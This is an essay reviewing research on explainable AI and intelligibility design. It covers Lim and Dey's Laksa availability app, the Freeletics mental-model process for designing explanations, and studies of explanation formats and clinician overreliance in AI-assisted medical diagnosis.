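These explanations are faithful because the naive Bayes classifier combines the features in this way. A neural network's output is generally not a sum of separate contributions from each feature, so feature attribution for neural networks needs other methods. But faithful explanations also reproduce the classifier's faults. If two features measure nearly the same thing, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, and its certainty ends up too close to 0% or 100%.

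### Explanations in a chat window

*Case Study for Supporting Intelligibility in Context-Aware Systems* (Möller, 2009) shows how some of these answers look in conversation, using an instant-messenger plug-in that Möller built with Dey as an outside supervisor. The plug-in monitored its owner's typing, open windows and earlier replies. When someone sent the owner a message, it immediately replied with a prediction, for instance that the owner would respond within one to five minutes.

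The sender could then type short commands. The command "im-why" returned five reasons, such as that the owner had more than one window open, which is a cut-off. "im-1" gave the value the computer had measured for the first reason, which in Möller's example was three open windows. "im-%" gave the certainty of the prediction, 80% in the example. The first message is a What answer, and the three commands ask for Why, Inputs and Certainty, in that order. The plug-in's decision tree drew on 68 features, so five reasons were already much shorter than a full list.

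Möller planned a six-week trial with twelve groups of people who would chat daily. Some would see explanations with every prediction, some only on demand and some not at all. Recruitment was difficult, and he presented only early ratings from an unfinished study. On a five-point scale, people who could ask for explanations rated them 3.30 for usefulness, compared with 2.89 from people who always received them. Of those who always received them, 89% would have preferred them on demand. Five reasons attached to every automatic reply would take up a lot of a chat window. The difference in ratings could easily be chance, but the preference is lopsided enough to take seriously.

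The plug-in also explained one person's behaviour to another, so a true answer to Why could reveal something the owner might not have wanted to share. For example, a sender who wanted to know when a reply would come could learn how many windows the owner had open. Jain, Farzan and Lee (2023), in *Co-Designing with Users the Explanations for a Proactive Auto-Response Messaging Agent*, worked on a more recent agent of this type and concluded that its explanations have to respect social norms because the agent mediates between two people.

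### What Laksa inferred and how it explained itself

Laksa had the same problem on a larger scale, since it used more of its owner's data. It classed each person as available, semi-available or unavailable. The status depended on who was looking, so someone could be available to family and unavailable to a friend at the same time. Laksa used rules to combine six inputs: who was looking, place, motion, sound, the phone's ringer setting and the calendar. It worked out place, motion and sound from the phone's sensors, using a different method for each, and its answer to Why took a different form for each.

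| What Laksa inferred | Method | Answer to Why |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Rules over the six inputs | A list of conditions |
| Place | Match between the phone's estimated position and places the owner had named | A map with two overlapping circles, one for the phone and one for the place |
| Motion | Decision tree over readings from the phone's motion sensor | Drawings of the phone's angle and movement, with the tree's limits marked |
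| Sound | Naive Bayes classifier over features of the microphone signal | Bars for and against the chosen sound |

Lim and Dey worked hard to make these answers readable. They renamed "low-energy frame rate" as "periods of silence" and explained that speech contains more pauses than background noise does. "Spectral entropy" became "pitch pureness", and a drawing of a pan flute showed the range of pitches. They also left out answers that nobody could use. What If was available only for the overall status, because users can't decide to change the entropy of a sound.

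Laksa simplified its explanations partly by hiding the most technical sound features, but in one of Lim and Dey's examples these features were among the strongest evidence that a sound was music. A user who asked why Laksa had reported music could learn that something important supported that conclusion, but not what it was.

### A phone rings in the library

Lim and Dey recruited 13 people, one of whom left after the training scenario. Only one had a background in a computer-related field. The participants each spent about two and a half hours going to places on a university campus, acting out three to six scenarios and thinking aloud as they questioned Laksa. They used a tablet instead of the phone, with prerecorded sensor data and a fixed set of six availability rules. An experimenter accompanied them and asked them to investigate what had happened. The study therefore provides evidence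 of how people look for an explanation once they have decided to, but little evidence of how often they would look for one.

In one scenario, the participant went to a library to fetch a book from the lowest shelf. As the participant squatted to find it, the phone rang loudly with a call from a coworker. Laksa had shown the participant as available because it had mistakenly located the phone in an office near the library, so the rule for libraries did not apply.

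When something went wrong, people's questions tended to follow a pattern, although nobody had to ask them in this order and no single person went through all of it:

1. They asked Why about the overall status, or looked at its Inputs.
2. They asked about the status they had expected, using either Why Not or How To.
3. Some used What If to enter the facts as they believed them to be and see whether the expected status came out.
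4. They turned to the input they suspected, such as place or sound, and asked Why again.
5. They checked its certainty and the certainty of the alternatives, then asked Why Not, or compared the answers to How To and Inputs.

Participants seem to have asked Why first partly because of how they worded their question. One said he chose it because he wanted to know why he was available. But in the library, Why was not the best question to ask first. "Available" was the default when none of the six rules applied, so a full answer had to explain why each rule failed. Checking the list of Inputs was quicker, and two participants soon noticed that it showed the wrong location. A wrong location is easy to spot among correct values because people know where they are.

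That method works less well for someone else's status. When participants checked whether a friend was free, they mostly read the Inputs and came up with an explanation that fit them. One participant saw that his friend's phone was lying flat and guessed that the friend was napping or eating. He then saw that Laksa had detected music and decided that he could probably interrupt. Most participants asked further questions only when they suspected a mistake.

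People also explored Laksa when nothing was wrong, and What If was useful for this. Two participants used it to check that family members could still reach them in an emergency. Almost nobody in the 2009 demand study thought of this kind of question, but Laksa's menu offered it. Using What If to find faults was harder, because users had to set up the whole situation correctly. One changed three inputs but overlooked the calendar, which was set to work, and got a status she did not expect. Another tried to reconstruct the library scenario but forgot to change the place from office to library.

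### Why people chose the longer answer

Several participants asked How To when Why Not would have given them a shorter answer. In the library, one participant asked when she would be semi-available. Laksa listed three conditions, and she had to work out which one had failed. "Why not semi-available?" would have identified it for her. People who use How To have to rule out the conditions that the current Inputs already satisfy, which the Explainer could do for them.

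Participants could also misread the list of conditions. The same participant saw "place is library" and thought Laksa had correctly located her, but this was a requirement, and the one that had not been met. Another participant, investigating why a friend in a meeting appeared to be available, read the requirement that the friend be talking as a report that the friend was talking. Both mistakes hid the fault that the participants were trying to find.

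A designer could prevent some of this by marking each condition as met or not met. That would combine How To with Inputs and give the information in a Why Not answer without the wording that some people disliked. One participant complained about the "excessive use of negatives". Negation may also have made learning harder for the Why Not group in the 2009 experiment. Another participant noticed, after trying both methods several times, that Why Not gave him much the same information as How To and Inputs together, with less effort.

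The length of explanations was a more general problem. Explanations of availability listed as many as nine reasons. One participant suggested showing three or four, and most participants paid attention to only one to three features of motion or sound. Another participant kept asking about a friend until she felt overloaded and became less sure whether the friend was listening to music or asleep. The menu also had too many questions, and one participant said she did not know which would help her.

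Lim and Dey recommend shortening the answers further and giving more detail on request. But many participants already fixed on one cause and ignored the rest. The man with the friend in a meeting saw that the friend was at the office and concluded that the friend was unavailable, although the rule also required talking. He kept looking for evidence that he was right and could not find the problem without the experimenter's help. A Reducer that shortened this rule to "at the office" would have reinforced his mistake. It seems safer to shorten a list of alternatives than a list of conditions that must all hold, even if the answer is longer than people say they want.

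Another way to keep an answer short is to put all the rules in one table. Lim and Dey mention that a participant who disliked clicking through separate reasons suggested this. It would probably work well with six rules, and people could see at a glance which conditions belong together.

### How explanations moved the blame

The library call annoyed participants, and they changed whom they blamed as they learned more. At first, four were annoyed with Laksa and two blamed themselves for not silencing the phone. Two of those four then reflected that the coworker should have seen where they were and not called. Once participants looked at the displayed status, they all blamed Laksa, because it had shown them as available to the coworker.

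Laksa's explanation showed that the location estimate was poor and that the library and the office were close together. Three participants then forgave the error, because they understood that locating a phone in these circumstances is difficult. Two judged Laksa more harshly, because they expected a phone to be as precise indoors as a satellite navigation device. Since all five were reacting to the same fault, their prior beliefs about location sensing seem to explain the difference. The explanation gave the cause of the error but not how common such errors are. Adding that indoor positions are often wrong by the distance between two buildings might have corrected the harsher participants' expectations, though Lim and Dey did not test this.

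This fits their later survey study, in which explanations harmed uncertain applications. Kay (2016), in *Designing for User-facing Uncertainty in Everyday Sensing and Prediction*, attributes the survey results to what people know about an application's accuracy. People who cannot see how accurate an application is tend to rate good and bad applications similarly. When they can see it, their opinion rises if the application is better than they had assumed and falls if it is worse. The surveys also suggested that displaying uncertainty can help after a mistake, because people can see how the mistake could have happened.

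On this account, a loss of trust is sometimes the correct result. If Laksa often confuses two neighbouring buildings, its owner should rely on it less in the library and silence the phone by hand. The two harsher participants, however, judged Laksa against a standard it could not have met.

The survey participants were judging hypothetical applications, so Kay also looked at a device that people own, the bathroom scale. It gives a single number with no indication of error. In about 26% of negative online reviews, people complained of too much error, but many reviewers misunderstood which kind of error mattered. For instance, they compared the scale with their doctor's, although a scale that always reads two pounds too high still tracks changes in weight accurately. In a separate survey, people who better understood how weight varies also trusted their scales more. This is only a correlation,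 but like the library scenario, it suggests that knowing why a measurement is uncertain can make people more tolerant of the uncertainty.

A percentage alone does not give people that understanding. Laksa's participants liked its certainty figures because they were short, and made up their own thresholds for them. One thought 73% was good enough because it was above 50%. Another accepted that a friend was listening to music because Laksa showed 93% certainty, and was confused to learn that the friend had been in a meeting. The probabilities of the alternatives can be more informative than the main figure. One participant noticed that Laksa gave talking a probability of 8% and became hesitant to call the friend. For predictions such as bus arrival times, Kay developed a chart that shows the possible times as a small number of dots that people can count. People's probability estimates were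 about 15% more precise with this chart than with a standard probability curve.

Certainty figures also cover only the outputs that the model can give. One participant checked whether Laksa had recognised squatting and found 67% for standing and 33% for cycling. The figures added up to 100% without including squatting, and the participant decided that squatting was a bit like both standing and cycling.

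### Fewer questions at a time

Lim and Dey's main recommendation is to offer users only one to three questions at a time instead of all of them at once. An application would first show What together with Certainty. Users could then ask Why, look at the Inputs or see the alternative Outputs. Why Not would appear next to each alternative, where people are likely to want it, and What If next to the Inputs, where they can change the values. One participant had asked for something similar, a flow chart to help her choose the right question.

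They also suggest using one picture to answer several questions, as Laksa's map did. Overlapping circles show why the phone is at the office, separate circles show why it is not at the library, and the distance between the separate circles shows what would have to change. Several participants referred to "the bubble thing" instead of naming a question, which suggests that they didn't need to classify what they wanted to know. Motion and sound are harder to show in one picture because they depend on many unrelated features.

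Lim and Dey did not compare the new menu with the old one, and they warn that easier explanations may not teach people the most. Lim's doctoral thesis, *Improving Understanding and Trust with Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2012), concludes that people are willing to use well-designed explanations, and that these can improve understanding and trust. The library scenario suggests that the sensing also has to be good enough to hold up when users inspect it, and that users need some idea of how hard sensing is.

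## The Freeletics fitness coach: a staged process for deciding what and how to explain

Lim and Dey themselves decided what Laksa would explain, and their participants struggled with long answers and a crowded menu. In *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice*, Eiband, Schneider and colleagues (2018) proposed a process that leaves much of this choice to users. They developed it with Freeletics, a company whose app generates workout plans. Eiband's doctoral thesis, *Supporting Users in Understanding Intelligent Everyday Systems* (2019), sets out the stages and the reasoning behind them.

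In mid-2017 the app built each user's plan from height, weight, past workouts, the number of training days the user wanted, and a goal such as losing weight or gaining muscle. It derived other values from these, including a performance level from past workouts. A plan could change when a user reported an injury, or because of how other users at the same fitness level performed. Users saw the finished plan, but not the data behind it or how the app used that data.

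Some users completed a whole week's workouts in one day. They knew how to operate the app, but interviews showed that they didn't understand why it had given them such an easy-looking workout. A usability test that only checked whether people could find and start their workouts would have missed this. These users lacked an answer to a Why question, specifically "Why an easy workout rather than a hard one?"

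### Three models of the same algorithm

In the first three of the five stages, the team compares mental models to decide what to explain. A mental model is a person's idea of how a system works, whether right or wrong.

| Stage | Question to settle | Who supplies the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert mental model | How does the algorithm work? | People who know the algorithm | A summary of its main steps and features |
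| User mental model | How do users think it works? | Users of the current app | A typical user's model, with its departures from the experts' model |
| Target mental model | What should users come to know? | Users, choosing among the differences | The users' current model plus the chosen information |
| Iterative prototyping | How can the app convey this? | Designers, within the company's guidelines | A series of prototypes |
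| Evaluation | Do people who use the prototype hold the target model? | Users of the prototype | Either a finished design or another round of prototyping |

Forty people took part over the whole project. (Eiband gives the number of stages as seven but lists five.)

For the experts' model, the team had access to the algorithm's workings through Freeletics. The real app's plans kept changing with its data, so the researchers treated the algorithm as a snapshot with fixed behaviour to have something stable to compare users' ideas with.

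To find out what users believed, the researchers interviewed them and asked them to draw how the app worked. They also used the critical incident technique, in which people describe in detail a specific event that went notably well or badly. Members of the group had already tried these methods in a study of personalisation and privacy in Germany and India, and had difficulty because words like "personalisation" and "algorithm" are often not in a layperson's vocabulary. Asking about one particular app reduced this problem, and the drawings revealed misconceptions.

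Users then chose which differences between the two models were most relevant, interesting and helpful to them, and how much detail they wanted. This let them pick information they would never have thought to ask about. The Freeletics design included only information that would help people train more efficiently and avoid injuries, since Eiband's aim is to tell users just enough to reach their goal.

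One way to write this down is to treat each model as a set of beliefs. If E is the experts' model, U is the users' current model and S is what users select, then the target model T is:

T = U ∪ S, where S contains only beliefs that are in E but not in U

As written, the target has a weakness because it includes all of U, even the user's mistaken beliefs. Suppose a user correctly believes that the plan depends on weight and goal, but wrongly believes that workouts are independent, so combining several does no harm. The experts' model also includes the performance level, the effect of feedback, and the spacing of hard and easy days. The user selects the performance level and feedback but skips the spacing because it sounds dull. Everything the user has learned is true, but the mistaken belief remains, so the user may well do a whole week's training in one day.

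The team can prevent this, because it records such mistakes when it compares the models. To do so, it has to add something that users did not select. That seems right when a mistake could injure someone, because even users who can judge what interests them can't tell which of their own beliefs are wrong.

### The prototype and its test

The prototype used text and animations within the app to explain the suggested plan, the data behind it and how those data had influenced it, including the user's performance level. In terms of Lim and Dey's toolkit, this answers What, Inputs and Why, and partly answers How.

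The Freeletics design does less to answer "How to be that" questions. Eiband distinguishes knowledge about one output, about how the system works, and about how to get the system to do something, and places the design under only the first two. A user could learn why the workout was easy, but the design did not aim to teach them how to get a harder one. The people who did a week's training in a day had, in effect, found their own way to a harder workout.

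Eiband's later research suggests that this omission matters. Eiband and colleagues analysed 45,448 reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant, then surveyed 286 people about the problems these reviews revealed. People wanted explanations, but greater control mattered more to them. They also cared more about the suggestion itself than about how the system had arrived at it. Netflix users, for instance, wanted to know more about a film so they could judge it without relying on their personal matching score. By analogy, someone with a puzzling workout might get more from "today is for recovery" than from an account of how the app calculates a performance level.

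In the evaluation stage, the team elicits users' mental models again, this time with the prototype, and compares them with the target. If they differ, the designers return to prototyping. Testing understanding and not just trust is a good choice, especially since Eiband found in a separate experiment that explanations without any information can raise trust about as much as real ones.

Still, a match with the target is hard to interpret. Eiband cites Donald Norman's warning that researchers cannot simply ask people for their mental models. People may act on beliefs other than those they state, be unable to put some of their knowledge into words, or say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who has just read that the plan depends on a performance level can repeat the sentence without being able to use it. A harder test would be to show participants an invented week of training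 and ask what the coach will suggest next, much as Lim and colleagues tested people on new cases in 2009.

The comparison also doesn't measure whether users act on what they understand. Eiband and colleagues wanted users to train more efficiently and avoid injuries, but a user can know why the plan includes a rest day and train that day anyway. The company could check whether the explanations changed behavior by counting how many users still did a week's workouts in one day after receiving them.

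A target model can also go out of date. Freeletics describes its algorithms as continuously learning from data from 58 million users, whereas the prototype explained a fixed snapshot. A team using the process on a live product would have to recheck the experts' model whenever the algorithm changed substantially.

### What the company contributes and what it can withhold

Hanna Schneider developed the idea for the project with a Freeletics employee, and four of the company's staff contributed their expertise in discussions. Eiband and colleagues did not have this kind of access when they studied the reviews of the four large apps, so they could not check whether a complaint reflected a real fault in the algorithm.

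Companies have reasons to disclose less about their systems. In *Out of Unmündigkeit*, Eiband, Schneider and Steinberger list the extra cost and effort, business secrecy, and uncertainty about what transparency means in practice. Designers also have little screen space, and explanations must suit the product's visual identity and navigation.

These interests enter the process at different points. Screen space and corporate design guidelines affect the prototypes, where everyone involved can see the compromise and argue about it. Secrecy can take effect much earlier. If a company leaves a feature out of the experts' model, users cannot select it, and the evaluation will not reveal the gap because the feature is also missing from the target. A team could reduce this risk by recording every item the company withholds, and why, before users make their selection.

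A company can give users a useful explanation while keeping the details of its algorithm secret. Freeletics explains on a help page that if a user rates a workout "very hard", a workout later in the week may change, depending on how much data the algorithm has about the user and how confident it is in its recommendation. This would help a user understand why Thursday's workout has become easier, without giving competitors a formula to copy.

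A company can also misuse explanations. As a thought experiment, Eiband and others compiled a set of deceptive designs, including one in which the explanation of a recommendation advertises further products. A fitness app could tell users that their progress is slow because they have not bought its nutrition plan. The five stages include no specific safeguard against this, although users who choose the content themselves would be unlikely to ask for such advertising.

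### Eight office workers and a coloured display

Eiband and colleagues built partly on an earlier field study of mental models, whose results raise difficulties for the idea of a target model. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) report a six-week study in a university's human resources department of a system that predicted whether a manager could be interrupted. A screen outside each of four managers' offices showed a colour ranging from red (do not interrupt) to green (free).

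To train the system, software had asked each manager once an hour for three months how interruptible they were, and had related the answers to sensor data such as typing and the sound of talking. The resulting statistical models agreed with the managers' reports in 94% to 98% of cases. Tullio and colleagues then stopped the learning so that they could compare users' beliefs with a system that didn't change.

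Eight of the managers' staff took part to the end. None had a background in programming or machine learning. The researchers interviewed them once before the screens went up and four times afterwards, about a week apart. At one site, the screens showed only the colour. At the other, they also showed up to three features that contributed most to the current prediction, which is a simple answer to the Why question.

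The eight people had four quite different ideas of how the system worked:

- Three thought that it compared the manager's current activity with an average from the past, which was closest to the truth.
- Two thought that it went through a fixed set of rules, such as checking for a phone call, then for voices, then for a calendar entry.
- Two thought that it recognised what the manager was doing and looked this up in a ranked list of activities.
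- One thought that the manager set the colour by hand.

These basic ideas hardly changed in the following weeks, whether or not the screen displayed features. The person who believed that the manager set the colour by hand was in the group that saw features, and thought they were the manager's reasons for choosing that colour. When the screen showed red although the manager was free, this person assumed that the manager had forgotten to change it. Two of the three people whose idea was closest to the truth had seen no features.

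Beliefs about the inputs did change. By the last week, people still named an average of only 1.75 of the inputs they had named in the first week. The number of correct inputs stayed at about two, so the improvement came from dropping wrong ones. Their reasons for ruling out inputs were not always good. One person correctly ruled out cameras, but only because cameras seemed "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the colour had not changed after a conversation in the office.

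The displayed features contributed little even to this improvement. When people learned of a new input from the screen, they had nearly always forgotten it by the next interview, except for sound. People may find it easier to remember that a system detects talking than that it detects which computer window is active.

### Can a design team move people to a target?

When a team adds accurate information to a user's existing mental model, the user can still fit it into a false account, as the person who believed in manual control did with every displayed feature. Similarly, a fitness coach user who thinks that a human trainer writes the plans might read "based on your performance level" as a description of the trainer's method. That user would learn the selected information but understand no better how the app works.

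Similarly, in a study by Eiband and colleagues, participants exploring a simulated flight-booking system tended to fit what they saw to their existing ideas instead of revising them. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) warns that mental models are often hard to shift once formed, even when people know of contradictory evidence. It also distinguishes functional models, which cover what a system is for and how to use it, from structural models, which cover how and why it works.

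But Tullio and colleagues did not test an explanation designed to correct the structure of people's mental models. Their screens named features without showing how the system combined them or how the training phase affected the colour, and Tullio and colleagues suggest this as one reason people's models stayed the same. Participants also had little need to work out the system. They reported relying on the display to decide whether to interrupt in only nine of 43 short questionnaires completed at the screens. The display could show an absent manager as free, because the system couldn't detect whether anyone was in the office. The study also had only eight participants, so it can't establish how common it is for people's models to stay the same.

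I expect the Freeletics process to work best with modest targets. An explanation could plausibly teach someone that Monday's feedback affects Thursday's workout, since this is a belief about one input and one result. If users misunderstand the whole system, the designers would need to explain how its parts fit together, preferably when people first open the app, before they settle on a theory. They should also interview users again some weeks later, because people who saw new inputs on the office screens had mostly forgotten them within a week.

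The office study also casts doubt on the second stage's use of a single typical user model. Eight people with similar jobs and the same system had four different structures in mind, and only three people shared the most common one. A team could instead keep two or three common user models and check its prototype against each. This would take more interviews, but a single combined model might not match any real user, and the team could use its limited screen space to correct a mistake that few users make.

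### Use beyond fitness

Eiband reports that Wiegand and colleagues adopted the process in 2019 to design explanations of how self-driving cars behave, and takes this as a sign that it is valid beyond the fitness app. The evidence is fairly weak, because Heinrich Hussmann co-authored both studies. The adoption does show that the stages make sense for a very different product, where a passenger may have only seconds to take in an explanation.

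Eiband also expects that other situations may need variants of the process. A later process, used for a hospital risk predictor, starts from users' questions instead of their mental models. To test whether the Freeletics stages are worth the effort, two teams could design explanations for the same app, one using the full process and the other only a designer's judgement, and then compare what users understood and did a month later.

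## An intensive-care diagnosis tool: choosing explanations from how clinicians reason

The Freeletics process lets users choose what an explanation covers, but people can't ask for help with a mistake they don't know they are making. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too early is unlikely to ask for reasons to doubt it. *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) starts instead from research on how people should reason and where they go wrong, and uses it to choose explanations that might prevent the errors. Wang and colleagues built an intensive-care diagnosis tool this way and tried it with 14 clinicians, who used many of the explanations roughly as intended. The researchers did not measure whether the clinicians made fewer errors, and later experiments only partly support the idea.

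### From reasoning errors to explanations

The framework has four parts, drawn from a review of work in philosophy, psychology, medicine and AI:

- How people should reason. Medical schools often teach the hypothetico-deductive method, in which a doctor forms a hypothesis, works out what else would be true if it were right, and looks for findings that would refute it.
- How explanation techniques produce answers. This part covers feature attribution, similar past cases, probabilities, and Lim and Dey's question types.
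- How people actually reason. They often use fast mental shortcuts, which can fail, especially when people are tired or short of time. Slow, careful reasoning can also fail if it relies on an inaccurate tool.
- Which explanations could reduce those errors.

A designer identifies the users' goals and likely errors, then uses the framework's links to find suitable explanations. Wang and colleagues work out these links for four errors in medicine.

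| Error | What goes wrong | Explanation meant to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | The patient resembles a familiar type of case, and the doctor overlooks a better match | Typical past patients for each diagnosis, and how this patient differs from them |
| Availability | A memorable diagnosis seems more common than it is | How common each diagnosis is |
| Anchoring | A first value or idea pulls later judgement towards it | The evidence for several diagnoses, and the changes that would overturn the first |
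| Confirmation | The doctor looks only for evidence that supports the first idea | Findings before diagnoses, and how common each diagnosis is |

A Why not answer can help counter anchoring, the tendency to hold on to an early judgment. Suppose a doctor sees low blood pressure and decides that the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A Why answer could strengthen this belief by showing that low blood pressure adds 1.5 to the model's score for sepsis. A Why not answer might show that it also adds 1.4 to the score for a heart attack. Because low blood pressure hardly separates the two diagnoses, the doctor then has a reason to look for a finding that does.

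Wang and colleagues also borrow the premortem, an exercise in which people assume that their decision has turned out wrong and try to explain how. A How to be that answer can help with this, for example by showing that the model would not predict sepsis if the patient's temperature were below 38 °C. What if answers show whether a small change in one reading would also stop the model from predicting sepsis, in which case the doctor might take that reading again. Both answers describe the model, however, and a patient with a lower temperature could still have sepsis.

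For availability, the remedy relies on Bayes' theorem:

P(disease | finding) = P(disease) × P(finding | disease) / P(finding)

Suppose 2% of patients have a certain disease, and a finding occurs in 80% of them and in 10% of other patients. A patient with the finding then has a 14% chance of having the disease. A doctor who recently saw a dramatic case might guess much higher, and showing the 2% rate is meant to correct that.

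To counter confirmation bias, Wang and colleagues recommend showing the findings before the model's diagnosis. After the Laksa study, Lim and Dey recommended the reverse order, with the output and its certainty shown first and reasons given on request. Wang and colleagues rely partly on research in which expert doctors tended to reason from findings to a diagnosis, while novices started with a diagnosis and looked for findings to match. But experts may work in that order because they know more, in which case making novices follow it might not help much.

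Another difficulty is that Wang and colleagues treat feature attributions as findings, but an attribution is always a contribution to a particular output. A chart of what counts towards sepsis therefore already suggests sepsis to the clinician. The diagnosis stays open only if the clinician sees the measurements without attributions.

### What the clinicians did with the tool

The model estimates a patient's risk of several conditions from the first 24 hours of vital signs. Wang and colleagues trained it on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, using XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The model's 833 features are seven statistics for each of 17 vital signs in each of seven time windows. Most of the explanations grouped these features by vital sign, because a chart with 833 bars would be too hard to read.

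The screen showed the vital signs over time, the predicted risk of each condition, how much each vital sign contributed to the prediction, and counterfactual rules. The tool calculated these contributions with SHAP, which splits a prediction into a baseline and one contribution per feature. Wang and colleagues treat the baseline as a measure of how common the condition is.

The 14 clinicians came from one hospital and were 24 to 29 years old. Most were residents, and on average they had spent only about two months in intensive care. In sessions of about half an hour, they diagnosed one or two real patients from the database while thinking aloud. The researchers sometimes prompted them to consider a particular explanation, so the sessions do not show how often clinicians would have opened each one without prompting.

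Most clinicians avoided the model's diagnosis at first because they wanted to form their own list of possible diagnoses. This supports showing findings first, but many also avoided the feature attributions and looked only at the vital signs. One clinician, after seeing that the model had been right about his first patient, started with the predicted risks for his second and reached wrong conclusions. The framework predicts this error, though this is a single case.

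Once they had a hypothesis, the clinicians wanted to know what the model had concluded. If a predicted risk was higher than they expected, they checked whether the vital signs justified it. Some assumed that their own diagnosis was wrong and looked for another. One said counterfactual rules were useful, even though nobody can change a patient's history, because "It's how you rank your differentials" (the candidate diagnoses). Others found the long rules tedious, and one skimmed them for anything unexpected. This gives the link for anchoring some support, at least as a description of how clinicians can use the answers.

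Other links needed changes. Three clinicians wanted to see earlier patients with similar symptoms and vital signs, even if their diagnoses differed. Users distrusted a single similarity score and preferred to compare the details themselves. They wanted to know how common a diagnosis was among patients like theirs, not just overall. In the example above, if the disease affects 10% of patients in the same age group and the finding is equally informative there, the patient's chance of having it rises from 14% to 47%.

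The attribution chart caused a problem that was not anticipated in the framework. One clinician saw that systolic and diastolic blood pressure, the upper and lower figures of a reading, counted in opposite directions, one towards a heart attack and one against, and thought this contradictory. A model can combine two related features in this way, but a doctor thinks of them together. Clinicians also asked for examination notes and heart traces that the model had not used, which could not explain the prediction but could help a doctor judge whether it was right.

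### Matching questions to goals

The companion paper, *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019), uses the framework to match question types to three goals. It adds a type called When, for questions about the kinds of case in which an output occurs. Example cases can answer these questions. The paper also extends Certainty to cover how common an outcome is, both overall and among similar cases, which the clinicians had asked to know.

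| Goal | Question types | How the answers help |
|---|---|---|
| Find and filter causes | Inputs, Why, Why not | Users spot an odd value, see what counted, or compare the output with the one they expected |
| Generalize and learn | Certainty, When | Users learn how likely an outcome is and study typical or borderline cases |
| Predict and control | How, How to be that, What if | Users read the rules, find a change that gives another output, or test a case of their own |

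Lim and colleagues know of no form of feature attribution that serves the third goal. A doctor can learn from an attribution that blood pressure counted heavily towards a prediction, but not how much higher it would have to be to change the prediction. They see this as a large gap in the field because attribution is among the most popular techniques.

The mapping can help designers notice when a planned explanation won't do its job, but it is supported by arguments rather than experiments. It also fits some users better than others. A refused loan applicant wants to change the model's output, whereas a doctor wants to diagnose the patient correctly. Raising a patient's blood pressure until the model stops predicting sepsis would not cure an infection. The clinicians used answers to "What if" and "How to be that" questions mainly to test a diagnosis. Users can ask the same question for different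 purposes, so a designer needs to know what they will do with the answer.

### Do these explanations reduce errors?

Naming an alternative gets doctors to consider it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to plan treatment for four real sepsis patients, with an AI display for three of the patients. For one patient, every version of the display mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display for this patient, 12 considered diuretics and nine prescribed them. Only one of the six who saw no display considered them.

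It is unclear whether this improved treatment, because Sivaraman and colleagues chose difficult cases on which doctors disagree. Physicians also became more confident when a display matched the plan they already had, which could reinforce a mistaken plan. A list of the patient's unusual features seems a safer prompt. It led four of five physicians to look harder at conflicting signs about one patient's heart, while a list of typical features had no visible effect.

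*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a randomized experiment on diagnosis. The experiment gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats. One format listed the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications. Doctors commonly recommend such lists to protect against anchoring.

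| GPT-4's output | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | +12.2 points | 30% |

For the list, the last column counts agreement with the diagnosis GPT-4 ranked first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. If so, an explanation meant to help doctors consider more diagnoses can lead them to consider fewer.

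However, the accuracy of the advice also differed between formats. GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis first in 65% of cases when it wrote a list, and reached it in 80% when it reasoned step by step. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained after adjusting for this difference, but disappeared when the analysis included only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. The list gave short justifications, whereas Wang and colleagues proposed showing how each finding counts for and against each diagnosis. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that showing alternatives protects against anchoring.

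The advice to show findings first has mixed support too. A model's output can certainly act as an anchor. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Researchers often measure the pull of such advice as:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

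An expert who moves from 30% to 40% after the AI suggests 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That may be sensible, since averaging two independent estimates often improves accuracy. In a related analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own, and more under time pressure. The AI improved performance overall, but experts also abandoned correct first judgements after wrong advice, at a rate of about 7%. This is overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

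Delaying the output might prevent some of these errors, but it could also reduce the benefit of good advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders was not significant. But seeing the AI's opinion first may help when it is right and do harm when it is wrong, and an average score can hide these opposite effects. Anyone testing the framework would need to report results separately for correct and incorrect AI opinions.

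Doctors may also detect bad advice without using the explanations. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 physicians in a simulated ward choose drug doses for sepsis patients before and after seeing a recommendation. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, so the physicians may have recognised them from experience alone.

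Nineteen of these physicians provided usable eye-tracking data. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found that the physicians looked more at the AI screen when a recommendation was unsafe, but not clearly more at any of the four explanations. The sample was too small to rule out a difference. What physicians said about an explanation's usefulness did not match how much they looked at it, which is a problem for any design process that relies on what users say they want.

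An explanation that people have to open may not reach those who need it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system that recommended no option and showed evidence for and against each one only on request. People made little use of it, and their decisions did not improve significantly. Someone who feels sure of an answer has little reason to click. An explanation meant to counter overconfidence probably has to appear automatically, perhaps once the doctor has entered a first diagnosis.

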